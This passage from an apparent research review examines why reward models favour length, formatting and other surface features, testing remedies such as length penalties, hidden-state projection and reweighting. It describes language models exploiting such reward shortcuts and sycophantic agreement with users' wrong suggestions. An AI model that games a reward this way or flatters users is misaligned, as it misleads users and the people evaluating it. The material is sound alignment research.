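Natural data have much weaker skews than those added pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often six surface features appeared in the preferred and unpreferred responses in a collection of 700,000 pairs. They also tested FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on that collection. The first column of figures in the table is calculated from their counts.

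| Feature | Share of responses with the feature that were preferred | FsfairX chose the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Bold text | 58% | 95.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15.0% |

The model favoured every feature that was more common in preferred responses and disfavoured the other two. The strength of its preferences is harder to explain, because lists and bold text had the same skew but the model chose bold text far more consistently. Simplicity bias could explain the difference if bold text were easier to extract, but in the experiment with added pairs, the smallest dose had a much larger effect for lists than for bold text. The counts also do not control for other differences between the responses.

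Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar comparison with 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, on which all four of their reward models had trained. When only one response in a pair contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models, as already mentioned, chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the models rely too much on surface features, but they too counted choices. To show excess reliance, they would have needed to compare the models' margins with 0.64, the margin that a 65.5% skew justifies.

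Another difficulty is that a reward model that learned faithfully from its labels would disagree with people about jargon in the edited pairs. In their figures, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the Skywork pairs in which only one response had it, but people favoured jargon less when it was the main difference between two responses. The labels may have rewarded something that tends to accompany jargon, such as expertise.

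A skew in the labels does not guarantee that a model will use the cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this on BERT and RoBERTa after training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They used a language model to remove a surface cue from the text without changing the correct answer, then measured whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested, and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa ignored cues for contradiction that BERT used, even though both had trained on the same examples. In a sentiment task, the models relied on none of the cues the method had found in the data. Simplicity bias would predict such differences if pretraining makes some features easier to extract, whereas the skew alone would predict the same reliance in both models. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for cues in RewardBench 2, a preference dataset,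 but did not test whether any reward model used them.

A shortage of data can also make a model rely on some features more than the labels justify. Leino and colleagues found that logistic regression trained with SGD gives weakly predictive features too much weight when examples are scarce. One overweighted feature does little harm, but the effects add up when many favour the same label. Length, lists, headings and bold text may combine like this in preference data, since each is weakly predictive and they tend to favour the same response. The excess shrinks as the training set grows, as the excess correlation with length did in WorldPM.

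### What reward models learn first

Finding out what a reward model learns first requires testing it during training, as Wang and colleagues did with WorldPM. Its training used each pair only once. They divided their validation pairs by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter than the rejected one. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% when the chosen response was longer and 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the "longer" pairs and rose on the "shorter" pairs, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

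This is the most direct evidence that reward models pick up length early, but it does not show that they learn length before anything else. A model that used only length would get nearly every pair right in the first group and nearly every pair wrong in the second. By the rough calculation used for RM-Bench, the early accuracies imply that being longer added about 0.37 standard deviations to the margin and being better added about 0.55. So the model already relied more on other cues than on length at the first measurement. The figure for length may be too high, since the difference in quality may be larger, and so easier to recognise, when the better answer is also longer.

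Later in training, accuracy held steady on pairs where the longer response won and rose on pairs where the shorter one won. If the model had only reduced its reliance on length, accuracy on the first group would have fallen, so it must also have become better at recognising quality. When Wang and colleagues used successive versions of the model to pick the best of 256 responses, the average length of the chosen responses also declined. The largest model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which they interpret as the discovery of a more general way to represent preferences.

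Simplicity bias and pair distance predict an early lead for length followed by slow correction. This pattern also fits the noisy version of gradient starvation, in which the pairs that length gets wrong keep supplying a training signal. It is evidence against lasting starvation, at least when the data are plentiful and the model sees each pair once.

Some early preferences last longer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tracked how reward models scored words related to agency (such as ability and achievement) and communion (such as warmth and friendship). Models built on different language models ranked the two groups differently. These rankings settled about a third of the way through reward training, and the gap between the models never closed. Training on more preference data narrowed it, but a large gap remained in some models after more than 630,000 preferences,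 possibly because their developers had used a regulariser that preserves the original language model's abilities. Part of a reward model's preference for long answers could likewise predate its training on comparisons.

Testing whether reward models learn length first would require checkpoints from the start of reward training, including the untrained model, and pairs that differ only in length. The WorldPM checkpoints are too far apart, since each update used 10,000 pairs, more than half the number in the WebGPT dataset.

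## Does removing one shortcut lead a reward model to quality or to another shortcut?

The accounts also differ on what should happen when developers remove a shortcut. If gradient starvation causes length bias, a model trained without a usable length cue should learn about quality, because the pairs that length used to fit will again provide a training signal. If simplicity bias causes it, the model should learn the next easiest cue, perhaps formatting or a confident tone. Under the statistical account, the model will use whichever remaining cues best predict the labels, which could include another shortcut.

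Adding a second shortcut to the earlier worked example shows how far one shortcut can replace another under the statistical account. Suppose that true quality has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.4 with formatting, and that length and formatting have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If the model's reading of quality has an error variance of 4, the best weights are 0.15 on that reading, 0.34 on length and 0.17 on formatting. If the model can no longer use length, the weight on formatting nearly doubles to 0.33, but the weight on the quality reading rises only to 0.17. With an error variance of 0.25, the model relies mostly on its quality reading with or without length, and removing length raises the weight on formatting only from 0.05 to 0.09.

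Even an ideal predictor will replace a removed shortcut with another if it measures quality poorly. This replacement can distinguish simplicity bias from the statistical account only when the remaining cue that is easiest to learn is not the most predictive one.

These predictions also assume that the model trains without the shortcut. Many remedies instead correct the scores of a model that has already been trained, which can reveal what the model has learned but can't make it learn anything new.

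### Why ranking accuracy cannot detect substitution

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a remedy that reduces one bias but leads the language model trained on the corrected reward to exploit another. Their formal argument starts from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the starting model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best language model for a reward $r$ is

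$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that these features are normally distributed in the starting model's responses, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Removing the reward's weight on length, $c_\ell$, then changes the average of any feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{c_\ell\,\Sigma_{j\ell}}{\beta}.$$

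For example, let $c_\ell/\beta$ be 0.5. If the covariance between confidence and length is −0.4, removing the length bonus raises average confidence by 0.2. Average true quality falls by 0.2 if its covariance with length is 0.4, and rises by 0.2 if the covariance is −0.4. These covariances are computed over the starting model's own responses, so a benchmark of fixed responses from elsewhere doesn't measure them.

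Lamparth and colleagues use this kind of set-up to construct four starting models for the same reward model, remedy and benchmark. With the first, the remedy improves quality without affecting other shortcuts. With the second, it improves quality but shifts another shortcut. With the third, it shifts another shortcut without improving quality, and with the fourth, it only reduces quality. Every benchmark score, including ranking accuracy, is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each response.

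They also prove that measuring quality and the other shortcuts in the language model's responses, with and without the remedy, is enough to tell the cases apart. This follows almost directly from how they define the cases. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none for which all these measurements had been reported.

The impossibility result means a benchmark cannot guarantee success, but its scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

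The formula for $\Delta_j$ also omits the reward's weight on confidence. A language model can become more confident after a length correction just because its shorter answers tend to be more confident, even if the reward model gives confidence no weight. Substitution in this sense is a change in the language model's behaviour and need not mean that the reward model has switched shortcuts.

### A length penalty with a side effect

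Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model. They lowered the reward by 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the response, and trained four models at each setting. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on TriviaQA, where the models had to write their own answers and state their confidence in them. The last column gives the AUC for using that stated confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

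| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 61% | 56% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 61% | 52% | 82% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 62% | 41% | 84% | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the models also became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence near the starting model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes responses longer and already receives lower scores from reward models.

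The evidence for a shift towards confidence is weaker than the evidence for harm. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy. The accuracy of the models with the largest penalty is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the models refused to answer more often or whether higher confidence earned them more reward.

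Their own data on another shortcut show how hard it is to predict where the change will appear. In about 14,000 responses from eight language models to people describing personal conflicts, responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. One might therefore expect a length penalty to make a model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with or flatter the user), but in the training experiment the models did not become significantly more likely to change their answers when a user questioned them.

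The reward model stayed frozen throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what a reward model learns when length stops being useful. It does show that removing a length bonus can make an assistant worse even when its answers get shorter and its multiple-choice scores stay the same.

### Is quality absent or outweighed?

If a reward model scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one, it may have failed to learn about correctness, or it may have learned about it but give length more weight. Removing the influence of length from the trained model should help only in the second case, so this correction can help distinguish the two.

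In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) had already applied this idea to image classifiers that relied on shortcuts. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on a small dataset where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The retrained classifiers did about as well as ones trained with methods designed to avoid shortcuts, so the frozen layers must already have contained the core feature.

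Fein and colleagues took a related approach with reward models but did not retrain anything. To find a direction for length, they averaged the final hidden states of padded answers and of concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. If $p$ is this direction, they replaced each hidden state $h$ with

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

and passed the result to the model's original final layer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one in the school mathematics test described earlier.

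| Reward model | Concise answer, before | Concise answer, after | Padded answer, before | Padded answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

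In the Allen Institute model, a penalty on length had cancelled most of the advantage of being correct. By the rough calculation used for RM-Bench, padding lowered a correct answer's score by 0.73 standard deviations before the correction and 0.22 after it, while being correct raised the score by about 0.9 both times. The model had learned to recognise correct answers, and removing one direction made its scores reflect this more clearly.

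The DeBERTa model had apparently learned only to favour length on this task, since its accuracy fell to about chance without the length cue. Severe gradient starvation would produce this result, but the model may instead be too weak to judge mathematics. It scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, where choosing among four responses at random would give about 25%.

This test can also miss information that the original final layer does not use. The DeBERTa model's hidden states might still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in a direction that does not affect that layer's output, and only retraining the layer would show it. Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that at least one reward model contains such unused information.

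### Biases that one direction cannot remove

The same correction worked well for hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the correction, the phrase's average effect on each model was between a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 3.6.

Results were less consistent for position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

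Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's incorrect suggestion. The models then preferred the suggested answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this in some cases, but usually with a drawback. On one set of tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its acceptance of correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with a user is sometimes evidence of the right answer, and the correction removed that evidence too.

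Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend slightly on how closely a response matches the style of particular language models, with correlations that averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37. They class this as another bias that resists linear correction, but the evidence is mixed. A linear classifier detected style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, well below the figures for length in most models. But removing one direction reduced the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.62, similar to the result for length.

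These results weaken the idea that reward models rely on one dominant shortcut and would score responses by quality if it were removed. A newer model can identify correct answers while its scores still depend separately on length, hedging, position and agreement.

### Changing the training data

Retraining on different data is a more direct test of the three predictions, because the model can learn something else. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added pairs that combined responses to different prompts. When only one response in a pair answered the prompt, they labelled it better, and when neither did, they labelled the pair a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% for a reward model built from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For language models trained on its preferences, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, rose from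 33.5% to 52.5%.

This is good evidence that the remedy works, but it shows less clearly why. Like the random pairs that Singhal and colleagues added, the new pairs make length less useful and also teach the model to check whether a response fits its prompt. Relevance is part of quality, but it is fairly easy to judge when the other response is about a different subject. A model could improve by learning relevance without getting any better at finding a mistake in a proof.

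*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) changes the data more precisely by adding altered versions of existing responses, a method called counterfactual augmentation. The responses in each new pair differ mainly in length or mainly in content. Kim and colleagues report that the reward model became less biased towards length and that a language model trained with it wrote more concise, content-focused responses.

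Pairs with the same content but different lengths discourage reliance on length, much as ties do, while pairs with the same length but different content provide a signal about quality that the model cannot fit using length. Training on each kind separately would help to test the starvation account. If removing the length shortcut is enough, pairs that differ only in length should improve the model's ability to judge content. If the model mainly lacks examples of quality, the pairs with different content should help more.

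Removing length entirely can also make a reward model worse. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu and colleagues (2025) found that two common remedies caused more failures on prompts where length matters. One balances length in the training data, as Singhal and colleagues did. The other gives the reward model two output heads, trains one to capture length, then discards it. If a user asks for a detailed explanation, a short answer is often worse, and a model that ignores length may miss this.

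For these prompts, length is partly a quality feature, and whether it helps depends on the request. All three predictions are based on the assumption that length is only a shortcut. A reward model that learned when length is appropriate would still give scores that correlate with length, so it would fail a test that requires no correlation.

### Changing the loss or correcting the finished model

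Other remedies leave the preference pairs unchanged. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits copies of the chosen responses to remove surface features such as formatting and verbosity, and measures how much the current model depends on those features. If the edits change the margin by an average of 0.6 without reversing the preference, the pair's weight in the loss falls from 1 to 0.4. The method updates the weights throughout training and keeps each one at 0.1 or above.

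Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the reward model after training instead. They find the units whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. They then fix each of these units, fewer than 2% of the total, at its median value so that it no longer varies between responses. They compare this method with a fixed penalty for length and with calibration, which estimates the average relationship between length and reward and subtracts it.

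The table gives RM-Bench results for both papers. The last two columns use the same rough calculation as before to estimate how much a more elaborate style and being the better response each add to a response's reward, in standard deviations of the margin.

| Model and remedy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Value of style | Value of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, ordinary loss | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
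| Qwen 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 8B, ordinary loss | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| FsfairX, unchanged | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.30 | 0.54 |
| FsfairX, fixed units | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

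Correcting for length changed how much style affected FsfairX's scores but did not make the scores track quality any better. The calibration overcorrected, so the model scored plainer responses higher. With DynaCF, quality affected the scores more as style affected them less, as gradient starvation would predict. But the statistical account also predicts this if the new weights make style less useful for predicting the labels.

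DynaCF edits only chosen responses, so it probably reduces mainly the weight of pairs whose chosen response has surface features to remove. A pair with a plain chosen response and an elaborate rejected one is more likely to keep its full weight. The method may therefore work partly by rebalancing the data, which doesn't require correcting a fault in how the network learns.

Fixing individual units had almost no effect on FsfairX in this test. It worked slightly better on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, raising Hard accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% but lowering Easy accuracy from 86.7% to 86.2%.

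Shinoda and colleagues also looked for other shortcuts in language models trained on the corrected preferences. With the Gemma reward model, a length penalty raised the average number of exclamation marks per response from 0.50 to 0.66. But the penalty reduced how often the reward model itself chose the response with more exclamation marks, from 68% to 59%, so the reward model does not seem to have substituted exclamation marks for length. The number of exclamation marks did not rise with FsfairX, so the increase may be chance.

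### A correlation of zero can hide a preference

The group-invariant method treats several shortcuts at once. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) consider changes such as lengthening a response or altering its tone as transformations that should not affect its reward. In practice, they measure features including length, vocabulary and sycophancy, then train with

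$$L = -\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2\sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r,\phi_j)^2.$$

Here $K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the two responses have similar shortcut features, and $\operatorname{corr}(r,\phi_j)$ is the correlation between the reward and shortcut $j$ within a batch.

The $K$ term requires a wider margin when responses have similar shortcut features, so like NormBT it gives more weight to pairs without obvious differences. But the effect must be small, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. Even when $K$ is 1, a pair with a margin of 0 has a residual of 0.525 instead of 0.5. If bias falls, most of the reduction therefore probably comes from the penalty on correlations. That penalty is risky because the measured features include a language model's ratings of helpfulness, which a reward model ought to track.

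The method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a similarly sized reward model from the project that assembled the training data. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But its accuracy on that benchmark was 90.6% on Easy comparisons and 46.9% on Hard ones, so it still strongly preferred elaborate responses.

Both results can be true because the penalty uses batches that mix responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives the longer of any two answers to the same question a higher score, but gives lower scores to all answers to questions that need long answers. The two effects can cancel in the correlation between length and score across the batch, even though longer answers still score higher when the model compares answers to the same question, as it does when choosing a response.

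Fein and colleagues found this problem with length calibration. Across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in their five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing the length direction from the hidden states reduced this same-prompt average to 0.04.

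The difference affected which answers the models chose. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy was 62.1% without a correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with the length direction removed. A shortcut that seems new after a correction may therefore be the old one, still present in comparisons that the test did not cover.

### What a successful remedy can prove

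A remedy can work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments with FsfairX, fixing units was meant to reduce surface biases, but the reward model still chose the longer response 63% of the time when labelling new preference pairs, and its preference for bold text rose slightly. A Llama model trained on those labels still improved its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.8% to 39.5%, and a Gemma model improved from 55.3% to 57.8%. Something other than a weaker preference for length or bold text must have caused these gains.

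DynaCF has a similar problem because its weights depend on the absolute change in the margin, and margins usually grow during training. If removing formatting always cuts a margin by 30%, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a weight of 0.7, while a pair with a margin of 3 gets the minimum weight of 0.1. The lower weight slows the growth of large margins, so the gains could come from this as well as from less reliance on formatting.

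Liu and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model's Hard accuracy was 41.3% with ordinary training, 38.5% when they calculated the weights once before training, and 50.0% when they updated the weights throughout training. They conclude that reliance on shortcuts develops during training, which would fit simplicity bias or gradient starvation. But before training, a reward model's final layer has not learned to score responses, so the early weights may have been close to random. The comparison shows that the weights need to come from a trained reward model, whichever account explains why that model relies on shortcuts.
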